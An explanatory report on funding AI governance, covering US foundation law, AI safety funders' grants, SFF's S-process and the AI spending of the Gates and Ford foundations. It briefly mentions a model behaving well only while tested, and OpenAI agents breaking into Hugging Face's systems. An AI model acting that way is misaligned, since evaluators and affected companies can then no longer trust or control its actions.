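# Whether large philanthropic foundations should spend more on AI governance, compared with government research centres

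## What is being compared, and what may a foundation pay for?

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the research and advocacy behind them. Private donors, governments and AI companies all pay for this work, in very unequal amounts. Most large philanthropic foundations give mainly to causes such as health, education or poverty, but they could move money into AI governance. People disagree about whether they should, and about whether foundations and the groups they fund do the work better than the research centres that governments have set up since 2023. Both disagreements depend on what a foundation is and what the law lets it pay for. American law matters most because many of the largest foundations are American.

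### Private foundations and the payout rule

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divides tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code into public charities and private foundations. A public charity, such as a hospital, university or think tank, draws its money from many sources. A private foundation typically has one major source, usually a family or a company, and most foundations make grants to other organisations instead of running programmes themselves. Large foundations invest the founder's gift as an endowment and give away part of it each year. Cohn (2026), in *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats*, put the assets of US private foundations at nearly $2 trillion.

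Section 4942 of the tax code stops a foundation from investing its money for ever and giving nothing away. Each year it must spend roughly 5% of its investment assets on charitable purposes. The method, in the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, is to take the average market value of the assets over twelve months, subtract 1.5% for the cash that any organisation needs on hand, multiply by 5%, and then subtract the tax the foundation has paid on its investment income (1.39% of that income). For a foundation with $10 billion and $500 million of taxable investment income, the sum in millions of dollars is

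(10,000 − 150) × 0.05 − 6.95 = 485.55

or a little under 4.9% of its assets. Grants make up most of what counts towards this minimum, but reasonable administrative costs count too, as do the foundation's own charitable projects and certain investments made for a charitable purpose.

A foundation has until the end of the following tax year to meet the minimum. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that misses it owes 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% if it has not made up the difference within 90 days of a notice. No rule sets a maximum, and a foundation that spends more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for five years. The one in the example could therefore give an extra $200 million to AI governance in 2027 and then spend a total of $200 million less than its minimum over the next five years. Few of the biggest foundations seem inclined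 to spend much more than the minimum. Cohn (2026) reported in September, in *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity*, that they only just exceed 5%.

### What "redirecting" can mean

The same $10 billion foundation could find money for AI governance in several ways, and a different party bears the cost each time.

The foundation could move money from existing grants to AI governance. Moving a tenth of its minimum payout would take about $49 million a year from its current grantees. To defend the choice, the board has to believe that an AI grant does more good than the vaccine or housing grant it replaces.

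A foundation could also spend its endowment faster. If it has $10 billion, raising the payout from 5% of assets to 6% frees $100 million a year without taking money from current grantees, though it leaves less for future ones. If the investments return 6% a year, a foundation that pays out 10% shrinks by 4% a year and has half its endowment left after about 17 years. The board would then need to argue that money spent in the next few years will do more than the same money, with its returns, spent later. Some AI donors already give on this basis. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with the philanthropy centre Stanford PACS, Cari Tuna said that she and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were approaching a "spend-down rate".

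In the mildest version, a foundation commits only new money to AI governance. If its endowment grows from $10 billion to $11 billion, its minimum payout rises by roughly $49 million, and the board can give that increase to AI governance. Existing programmes keep their budgets but forgo the growth they might have expected. This version is probably the easiest to get past a board, because the foundation does not first have to decide that its old causes matter less. However, it provides no money for AI governance in a year when markets fall.

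### AI safety, AI governance and policy capacity

AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. An example is finding a way to detect a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. AI governance includes drafting a law that requires companies to run that test. Policy capacity is the people, knowledge and organisations that let a government understand AI and make and enforce rules about it. A country with a strict AI law can still have very little policy capacity if nobody at the regulator can tell a good test report from a bad one.

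Grants in this area mostly pay for people's time. A grant to a think tank, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pays analysts to study questions such as how a government could verify a company's safety claims. A fellowship such as the one run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies, which adds directly to policy capacity. A model-testing group such as METR measures what new models can do. Its work falls between safety and governance, because both regulators and companies can act on the results. A litigation grant might pay lawyers to argue in court that an existing consumer-protection law covers a chatbot that harmed a child. A grant for public campaigning pays for advertising, polling and the wages of organisers who try to make voters care about AI rules.

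Funders draw the boundaries differently. Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, counts think tanks and training people for government posts as part of its AI safety work, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack. Eric Sears, who directs the MacArthur Foundation's technology programme, has described grants that focus on the people most at risk of harm and support research on the social effects of generative AI, networks of advocates, and work on AI and geopolitics. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace this difference to two communities. One grew out of AI ethics and concentrates on issues such as discrimination and transparency. The other concentrates on catastrophic risks, puts more weight on technical research, and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving by evidence and calculation. Both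 communities try to shape laws and company rules, so AI governance as defined above includes their policy work.

Spending on AI governance excludes what Campos and Schiff call AI as a tool. A foundation that pays for software to read medical scans or answer questions about housing benefits is spending on health or housing, and a large "AI" figure in an annual report may consist mostly of such grants. The distinction matters most for established foundations, meaning large endowed grantmakers such as Gates, Ford or MacArthur whose main causes lie outside AI. It matters less for specialised funders, meaning those with a dedicated AI safety and governance programme, such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

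### Two questions in one comparison

A foundation provides money, and a government AI centre, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, is a public body that tests AI models or researches their risks. Asking which is better therefore combines the question of who should pay for the work with the question of who should do it.

The case for taxpayer funding is that safe and well-regulated AI benefits everyone, and that voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike. Tuna argues for philanthropy because governments must justify their decisions to voters and companies must answer to shareholders, so donors are freer to back unproven or unpopular work. Sears adds that companies have a part in shaping regulation but that nobody can rely on them to act alone. The public also funds part of these donations through tax relief. Collins,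 DeVaan and colleagues (2026), who are critics of big philanthropy, estimate in *Gilded Giving 2026* that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-wealthy American donates. At that upper bound, a $100 million gift costs the donor $27 million and the public $73 million.

Who should do the work is a more practical question. Suppose $10 million is available for testing new models. It could pay for staff at an independent group or at a government centre. The better choice depends on which can hire good people, see models before release, use classified information and publish unwelcome results.

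Who should pay for the work is a separate question from who should do it. Someone can think that taxpayers should pay and that independent groups do better work, since governments can award grants and contracts to outsiders. Someone else can think that the best testers work in government and that a foundation should help pay for them, as far as the rules on gifts to government allow.

Foundation and government funding figures also need to be compared with care, because they can describe money at different stages. A pledge is money a donor has publicly promised, a commitment is money a donor is bound to pay under a signed grant agreement, and a disbursement is money actually paid. In the US federal budget, an authorisation is only a ceiling set by law, while an appropriation is money Congress has provided. Comparing a donor's ten-year pledge with one year's appropriation is not very informative,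 since the two also cover different periods.

### The limits on lobbying

Much governance work aims to change the law, and private foundations face a stricter rule on this than other charities do. Section 4945 of the tax code in practice bans them from direct lobbying, "grassroots" lobbying through the public, and intervening in election campaigns, by taxing whatever they spend on these activities. According to the IRS's summary, the first tax is 20% of the amount, plus 5% (up to $10,000) on any manager who knowingly agreed to the spending without reasonable cause. If the foundation does not correct the expenditure, it owes another 100%.

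The ban dates from the Tax Reform Act of 1969. In *Private Foundations and Policymaking*, Troyer and Varley (2002) note that the Treasury's main study of foundation abuses, from 1965, had not mentioned lobbying, and they attribute the ban mostly to Congress's hostility to foundations at the time. Both advised foundations for a living, and their paper stresses how much the rule still allows.

A lot of advocacy does not count as lobbying. A statement to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. "Specific legislation" includes a concrete proposal that nobody has yet introduced, but not a general topic. A foundation may therefore tell a senator that the government needs the power to test advanced models, even while a bill on testing is before the Senate, as long as it does not refer to the bill. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying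 only if it also urges people to contact officials about the legislation. Apart from a special rule for some mass-media advertising, a foundation can pay for a public message that attacks a bill by name, as long as the message does not urge people to contact officials about it.

The lobbying ban does not cover efforts to influence decisions by government agencies or courts, including lawsuits. Troyer and Varley give the example of a 2001 rule that barred nearly all road-building on 58.5 million acres of national forest. Nonprofit groups, some with foundation money, held hundreds of meetings with officials over three years to press for the rule. None of this was lobbying, because the rule was a regulation. For the same reason, a foundation may press the Commerce Department over export controls on AI chips.

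The tax code also lists exceptions, and two of them matter most for AI policy. One is for nonpartisan analysis, which may still take a position. In an IRS example, a foundation's report sets out the costs and benefits of pesticides under various conditions and concludes that legislators should regulate them promptly. The report qualifies because it gives readers enough facts to reach their own view, while a project that collects only the evidence for a ban and backs pending bills does not qualify. A study of licensing for AI developers could presumably recommend licences if it also gave readers enough facts to reach their own view and the foundation didn't send it only to people on one side of the argument.

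The other exception is for technical advice that a legislature asks for. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* requires the request to be in writing and in the name of the committee or other body, and the reply to be available to every member. The foundation may give opinions about legislation if they bear directly on the request. An e-mail from one senator's aide asking for comments on a draft bill does not meet the test.

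The remaining exceptions cover discussion of broad social problems and lobbying about the foundation's own powers and tax status.

### Public charities, 501(c)(4) groups and LLCs

Foundations usually support work on a particular bill by funding a public charity that does some lobbying. The IRS (2004) explained in an information letter that a foundation may give such a charity general support if the two have no agreement, written or oral, that the money will go to lobbying. It may also fund a specific project, up to the amount the charity has budgeted for the non-lobbying parts. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, one foundation can give up to $800,000. The IRS added that a foundation need not consider who else is paying, so two foundations that give $500,000 each can cover the whole budget, including the lobbying, without either owing tax.

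The charity also has its own limit on lobbying. Most public charities can choose the sliding scale set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. It lets them spend on lobbying an amount equal to 20% of their first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, falling in steps to 5% of spending above $1.5 million, with a total cap of $1 million. A think tank that spends $5 million a year may therefore use up to $400,000 for lobbying.

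A 501(c)(4) group, or social welfare organisation, is not subject to those limits. The IRS allows it to make lobbying its primary activity and to do some campaign work. Donors cannot deduct gifts to it. A private foundation can make a grant to such a group, but the grant agreement must rule out lobbying and the foundation must make reasonable efforts to ensure compliance. These restrictions remove much of the reason to fund a 501(c)(4) group.

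Some donors give through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business entity, instead of a foundation. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did so in 2015 with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which makes grants, invests in companies and pays for advocacy. Brakman Reiser and Dean (2023), in *The Rise of Philanthropy LLCs and the Erosion of the Bargain*, see this as a retreat from the 1969 settlement, in which foundations kept their tax advantages and accepted limits on politics, a timetable for giving and public disclosure. None of these conditions apply to an LLC, and its owners can take the money back. They pay more tax than they would with a foundation, though Brakman Reiser and Dean argue that careful planning keeps the difference small.

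| | Private foundation | Public charity | 501(c)(4) group | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required payout | About 5% of assets a year | None | None | None |
| Lobbying | Taxed, in effect banned | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited under tax law |
| Election campaigns | Banned | Banned | Allowed if not the main activity | Allowed under campaign law |
| Donor's tax deduction | Yes | Yes, with higher limits | No | Only when the LLC gives to charity |
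| Public filings | Yes, naming major donors | Yes | Yes | None required for its giving |

A donor can use several of these forms at once. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the grants it recommends come from a public charity, a 501(c)(4) action fund, the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds (accounts at a public charity from which donors recommend grants), and the staff who investigate the grants work for an LLC. The action fund can pay for a grantee to lobby for an AI bill. A private foundation such as Ford or MacArthur has to avoid earmarking its grant for lobbying, so the grantee must pay for that work with money from elsewhere or from general support.

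## How much do specialised AI safety funders give, and how do they choose?

Specialised funders gave about $570 million to AI safety and governance in 2025, and about 70% came from Coefficient Giving. Both numbers are rough because funders count different things and some fund each other. Coefficient's staff mostly seek out grantees, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software to turn the opinions of a dozen outsiders into grant sizes.

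### Growth since 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI, relied for years on a few private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel. Campos and Schiff place the turning point in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. FLI used the gift to make research grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began an AI risk programme in 2016 and had made $330 million in grants by 2023.

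Most of the early money paid for technical research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians began to ask for advice on AI, and Open Philanthropy and other funders quickly increased their governance grants. By then the field also had several smaller funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, Longview Philanthropy, which began in 2018, and SFF, which began in 2019 with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Funding has since grown steeply but unevenly. Coefficient's main AI fund lists about as much for 2025 alone as Open Philanthropy had granted in its first seven years, while SFF's annual total rose from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025.

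### What each funder gives

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists current funders in detail. Manifund, a small grant platform, appears in its own list and warns that many of the figures are best guesses from public information. The amounts below are from 1 November 2026 and exclude the OpenAI Foundation, whose money comes from its stake in an AI company.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
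|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025: grants listed by two funds, one of them not only for AI. 2026: allocation for all catastrophic risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly other donors' money. The 2026 figure is a target that Longview has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | up to $100m | 2026 includes animal welfare and other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | $100m | Money it plans to "mobilize" from a pool of donors |
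| SFF | $35m | $64m | Recommended grants, some of them conditional |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Its first round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Mostly academic research. 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11m | Small grants to individuals and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | A year's share of €50m committed over three to seven years |
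| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations through its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August |

The 2025 column adds up to $566 million and the 2026 column to about $1.6 billion. The largest 2026 entry also covers biosecurity and other dangers, so the 2026 total is not a forecast of AI safety spending.

Coefficient's figures need the most care. The $409 million for 2025 consists of $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from its GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Some of that $85 million should probably count as AI spending, but certainly not all of it. The public grant lists are also incomplete. By mid-October they showed $287 million for 2026, but they omitted $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million to the research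 group Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. If all three grants were made in 2026, Coefficient's known AI-related grants for the year total at least $527 million.

These figures are commitments, and much of the money arrives later. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies Coefficient's grant notes, the non-profit FAR.AI received a three-year grant of $28.7 million in September 2025. The whole sum counts towards 2025, though FAR.AI may spend under $10 million of it in a year. The total for a year with several large multi-year grants therefore overstates the work paid for that year.

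Coefficient and Good Ventures have also committed $4.5 billion over 2026 to 2028 to global health grants that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Of this, $1 billion is for 2026, the same as Coefficient's allocation for catastrophic risks.

Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now also makes grants, so some of that money may be counted in both rows. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pays some grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its last money into Lightcone Commons and left about $0.9 million to its successor. Astralis and Macroscopic ran a joint call for proposals in October with around $10 million to allocate, and either could report that money as its own.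 In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund attributed some money to Lightspeed Grants in its total of recommendations, but to its own fast grants in its total of expected payments. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture. The identifiable overlaps total perhaps $50 million in 2026, or about 3% of the column.

### How much goes to governance?

No funder in the list publishes a split between governance and technical research, and many grants pay for both. The FAR.AI grant, for example, covers a technical team, a fellowship and a governance team. Other grants are easy to classify, such as the $11.5 million over two years that went to a think tank, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

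SFF's 2025 grants can be sorted by what each grantee mainly does. About $12 million of the $34 million went to groups that clearly work on policy, law or standards, such as the AI Policy Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a RAND Corporation centre on technology and security. The total rises to about $19 million if one adds forecasters, journalists, model testers and MIRI, which now puts much of its effort into arguing for international limits on AI. The governance share is therefore between 36% and 56%, depending on how one classifies about eight grantees. The remainder is not all technical AI work, since more than $2 million went to SecureBio and SecureDNA, which work on biological threats.

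There is only indirect evidence of Coefficient's governance share. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (training and supporting people who enter the field). Subtracting this from $409 million leaves $58 million, or 14%, for governance and everything else. However, the governance share could easily be twice as high, because the $351 million may include grants missing from the public lists, and field-building includes training people for policy jobs.

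Suppose governance received 15–30% of Coefficient's money, the range above for SFF, and a quarter to a half of the other funders' money. The total for 2025 would be roughly $100–200 million, or a fifth to a third of all specialised funding. This is a guess, and better grant records could move it by tens of millions of dollars in either direction.

### Choosing a cause

Coefficient and other funders with roots in effective altruism usually choose a cause before they choose grantees. They compare causes on importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how far extra money would go towards solving it) and neglectedness (how little money it gets now). A rough formula puts these together:

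good per extra dollar ≈ value of solving the problem × share of it that doubling the money would solve ÷ money spent on it now

If solving a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, the world spends $500 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 2% of it, then an extra $1 million does about 1,000 × 0.02 ÷ 500 = 0.04 units of good. If a second problem is worth 100 units and gets $5 billion a year, and doubling that would solve 5% of it, an extra $1 million does 100 × 0.05 ÷ 5,000 = 0.001 units, a fortieth as much. If spending on the first problem rises to $1 billion and the other inputs stay the same, its advantage halves, so the formula favours small fields, but less as their funding grows.

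For AI, the inputs are mostly judgement. Campos and Schiff note that catastrophes are rare and extinction can happen only once, so funders cannot learn from past cases and have to use indirect signs of progress. They also have to estimate counterfactual impact, which is how much a grant changes what would have happened without it. The dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is about this estimate. Critics say the money helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the same sum elsewhere, so the grant barely affected the pace and may have bought some influence over safety.

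### Finding grantees

Most large-scale AI safety funding goes to groups that a funder's staff have sought out. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research. It has 119 people working on grants, 43 of them in AI teams, or about $9.5 million of the 2025 total for each member of those teams. Macroscopic accepts proposals by e-mail but doesn't answer most of them, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. Staff who follow a field for years can spot a gap and ask someone to fill it, but they may never consider people outside their networks.

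In September, Coefficient Giving tried to widen its search by launching *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with a list of projects it wants to see. The funding comes in stages, as for a start-up: $200,000 to $2 million at first, then up to $20 million, then $200 million or more.

Longview mainly advises donors. It designs a giving strategy for each donor and investigates and recommends grants, and the donor makes the final decision. The advice is for people who give at least $1 million a year, though those who give over $100,000 can join its private funds. Through Longview, a donor with no knowledge of AI can start funding the field without hiring staff.

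Some funders invite applications through open calls. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. In their joint call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic asked how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. They promised a decision within eight weeks on an application that should take under an hour. Open calls attract far more proposals than they can fund. One $1 million call by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications and funded 33. Decisions can also run late. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls in May with decisions due in the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November.

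In regranting, a funder gives small budgets to many individuals, who can each make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's regrantors often do this within days. SFF has about 40 "speculators" with $400,000 to $500,000 each, who approve fast grants between its annual rounds. A regrantor can back a stranger's odd idea without persuading a committee, but is also more likely to fund friends, and a bad grant may go unnoticed until the money is spent. Manifund publishes every grant, so outsiders can at least object.

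### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) leaves most of the judging to part-time outsiders called recommenders. Its procedure, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), is meant to let a donor use several people's expertise without giving any of them control of the money. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders, six on the main track, three on a track that emphasises fairness and three on one that emphasises freedom.

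An applicant first asks for a fast "Speculation Grant", because only applicants who get one can be sure that the recommenders will consider them. The recommenders skim the applications and study some of them closely. For each application, a recommender draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given sum. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each one direct another dollar. The recommenders debate and revise their curves. Software simulates where the money would go, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

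In a simplified example, a donor has $800,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. For each successive block of $100,000 they could direct, the donor gives Ana ratings of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and Ben ratings of 8, 7, 6 and 5. The eight highest-rated blocks are five of Ana's and three of Ben's, so Ana directs $500,000 and Ben $300,000. Three groups have applied, and the recommenders value each successive $100,000 as follows.

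| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 10, 8, 5, 2 | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| Testing group | 9, 7, 6, 4 | 9, 5, 3, 1 |
| Fellowship | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8, 7, 4, 2 |

Ana and Ben take turns allocating $100,000 where they think it will do the most good, taking into account what each applicant has already received from either of them.

| Turn | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Think tank (10) | Testing group (9) |
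| 2 | Think tank (8) | Fellowship (8) |
| 3 | Testing group (7) | Fellowship (7) |
| 4 | Testing group (6) | budget spent |
| 5 | Think tank (5) | budget spent |

The think tank and the testing group end up with $300,000 each and the fellowship with $200,000. Ana values the testing group's first $100,000 at 9, but Ben has already provided it, so on her second turn she compares the think tank's 8 with the testing group's 7.

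Without turns, whoever gives last has an advantage. If Ana had to spend her whole budget first, she would give $200,000 to the think tank and $300,000 to the testing group. The testing group would then have enough, so Ben would put all his money into the fellowship, which only he cares about. The fellowship would get more than if they took turns, and the think tank would get $100,000 less. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that adapts the S-process, describes the same problem among donors, who would each rather give last. It divides the cost of a project among the donors who want to fund it, in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one is giving $10 million and another $5 million, the first pays twice as much as the second.

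The design protects minority opinions. Only Ben likes the fellowship, but it still gets a quarter of the money, whereas a committee that needed both votes would have given it nothing. In SFF's 2025 round, MIRI received $1.6 million, and recommenders in the freedom track accounted for all but $46,000 of it. SFF also adds a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves average everyone's. It favours applicants that many people rate fairly well. In the example, its first three blocks would go to the testing group (9), the think tank (7) and the testing group again (6), and none to the fellowship. It provided $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI.

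Recommenders who misread the curves may also recommend something they don't believe, without anyone noticing. A recommender in the 2026 round explains in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that recommenders never enter a grant size, because the curves set it. One experienced colleague had drawn every curve to reach zero by $1.7 million, which would have capped every grant at that level, and changed some of them after an objection. Someone who thought they might be that colleague replied that the curves made more sense in context.

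Matching pledges make the curves harder still. SFF pays these only if the grantee raises money from other donors, for example one dollar for each outside dollar. They made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025, so more than a quarter of the total depended on gifts from others. The critic suspects that several recommenders left the matching settings at their defaults.

### SFF's 2026 round

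SFF's main round for 2026 was its largest, but it was poorly forecast. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient, joined Tallinn as a second funder. SFF had estimated that it would distribute $14–28 million. By mid-October its page showed $63.13 million in recommendations, spread over 115 grants to 114 organisations, which was about $1.4 million less than the total SFF first published on 30 September. Recommendations in the freedom track alone came to $31.22 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million. Those in the main track, which SFF had expected to be the largest, came to $13.49 million. Applicants could hardly have planned for these amounts.

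Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process for SFF, admitted that month that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also said the company had declined to process some grants that recommenders supported. Some of these problems came from new eligibility rules SFF tried, including some meant to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. SFF had also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and its messages wrongly implied that the panel could approve or veto grants.

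SFF has named four of that panel's nine members. Three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received money in the 2025 round. People who know the field well enough to advise on it often depend on the same funder, so some conflict of interest is hard to avoid. The extent of the conflict would be easier to judge if SFF named the other five members.

In the essay, the recommender also complains that the required tasks took much longer than the 30 hours SFF had told recommenders to expect, that notes vanished from the software, and that applicants waited five months from the deadline to a decision. SFF's organisers replied in the comments that their logs showed one note reverted and three cut short, that proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200, and that speculators had approved over $8 million in fast grants in April and May. Another recommender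 from the round endorsed the criticism. The first recommender still thinks SFF does more good than harm and that its choices probably achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

Lightcone Commons promises to fix much of this with shorter applications, monthly rounds and evaluators who earn 2% of the money they direct. Donors pay a total fee of 5%. Its first round has closed, and it expects the grants to total about $45 million, three times the low end of its first estimate. That total is better evidence of how much donors want to give than of how well the evaluators choose.

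### Dependence on a few donors

Cari Tuna and Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient's money, and Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025. Coefficient and SFF supplied $444 million of that year's $566 million total, or 78%. Leaving out Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund lowers this only to 75%. The share from these three donors could be a few points lower, because Coefficient has other donors and the total omits Astralis. In 2026 more funders are giving large sums, but SFF has become less of an alternative to Coefficient, since Moskovitz is funding 46% of SFF's main round.

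Coefficient's staff and SFF's recommenders make separate judgements, so SFF can support a think tank that Coefficient has turned down, even when Moskovitz funds both. For a grantee, this independence may matter more than whose money it receives, at least until the donor wants to spend less.

If Coefficient cut its grants by a quarter, the rest of the field could not make up the difference. In 2025, a cut of that size would have removed about $102 million, nearly three times SFF's whole budget. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case a market crash could shrink both sources of funding in the same year.

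The dependence is clearest in groups that check the work of AI companies. Redwood Research helped OpenAI investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That figure may be one year's share of the two-year grant that Manifund lists. A legislature would have funded a public inquiry into the same incident, and no single donor could have ended it.

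Concentrated funding also affects what researchers propose. Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy's large and steady funding let it spread its strategic preferences through the field. This can happen without any orders from the funder, because if one organisation supplies 70% of the money, a researcher with an idea its staff dislike has good reason to work on something else. SFF used its power more directly in October, when it withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher over public statements it found objectionable.

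A small donor who gives $1 million to a group that Good Ventures fully funds may simply save Good Ventures $1 million. According to the essay on SFF, Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip these groups and support good projects it won't fund. The gift does more if it goes to a group that Good Ventures has turned down for reasons the donor doesn't share, such as Good Ventures' wish to limit its political exposure.

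Several funders are trying to reduce reliance on any single donor. SFF says its matching pledges are partly meant to make grantees more independent. Astralis draws on well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers set up the GTR fund in September. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund finds no sign that the money was paid out.

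A large foundation from outside the field could change these proportions quickly. A $10 billion foundation could free $49 million a year by moving a tenth of its minimum payout. That amount would have made it the third-largest funder in Manifund's list for 2025, ahead of SFF.

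## What do the largest foundations spend on AI now?

The large established foundations together probably spend $40–100 million a year on AI governance. Their total AI budgets are several times bigger, but they spend most of the money on AI tools for clinics, schools and farms. Two newer funds, the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, are far richer because they hold shares in AI companies. Together they own about $240 billion on paper, compared with $18 billion for the Ford Foundation. By December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars, while Anthropic had not announced when its fund would start giving.

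### The Gates Foundation

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion for AI over two years. About $400 million is for education, $400 million for health care, $100 million for agriculture and $100 million for data sets in languages that few AI models handle well (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*). The money will support a tool that helps teachers rework lessons around the ideas their classes understood least, another that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they overlooked, and an app that advises farmers on weather, pests and fertiliser. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects the total to rise (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*), but he also said that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

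All four parts of the pledge fund the use of AI. The language data could prevent some harm, since a health chatbot that misunderstands a question can give dangerous advice, but the money for it doesn't go towards writing or enforcing rules. Bill Gates does worry about misuse, and in a post in August he listed fraud, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the things AI will make easier. Pollard describes his foundation's main response as spreading the benefits to people who would otherwise miss them, with less attention to safeguards.

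AI companies are partners in much of this work. OpenAI has committed $50 million alongside the foundation to train health workers in Rwandan clinics, and Anthropic is helping with vaccine development and with data on local crops.

In July 2025, the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and other funders had already promised the same amount, $1 billion over 15 years, for AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. That is only $67 million a year for the whole group, and this money is also for using AI.

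### The Ford Foundation

Ford funds more than 2,300 groups. In October 2026 its new president, Heather Gerken, announced its biggest change of strategy since 2015. *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026) lists seven new funding areas: racial justice, gender equality, public safety, a fairer economy, international cooperation, reliable public information, and democratic government under the rule of law.

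AI is not one of Ford's seven programmes, but it could come under several of them. A grant to a union that bargains over automation would fit the programme on the economy, research on faked election videos would fit the one on information, and a project on international AI standards would fit the one on cooperation between countries. Ford will publish its plans for each area in stages during 2027, so AI groups do not yet know which budget they will compete for.

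Pollard (2026) reports in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers* that a Ford spokesperson expects about $700 million in grants in 2027 and says the figure could rise. That is 3.9% of Ford's $18 billion endowment. Under the payout formula, a foundation of that size must spend almost $890 million a year, less a small deduction for tax. Administrative costs and other qualifying spending presumably cover much of the gap of about $185 million between the required spending and the expected grants. Ford has to spend the rest anyway, and could put some of it into AI governance without taking money from current grantees.

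Ford also plans larger, multi-year grants for general support, which grantees can spend as they choose. This may matter as much to AI policy groups that lobby as the choice of programmes, because general support is the easiest money for them to take from a private foundation. Some existing grantees will lose their funding as old programmes close, but Ford's officials told Pollard it was too early to say which.

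### Humanity AI and the 2023 pledge

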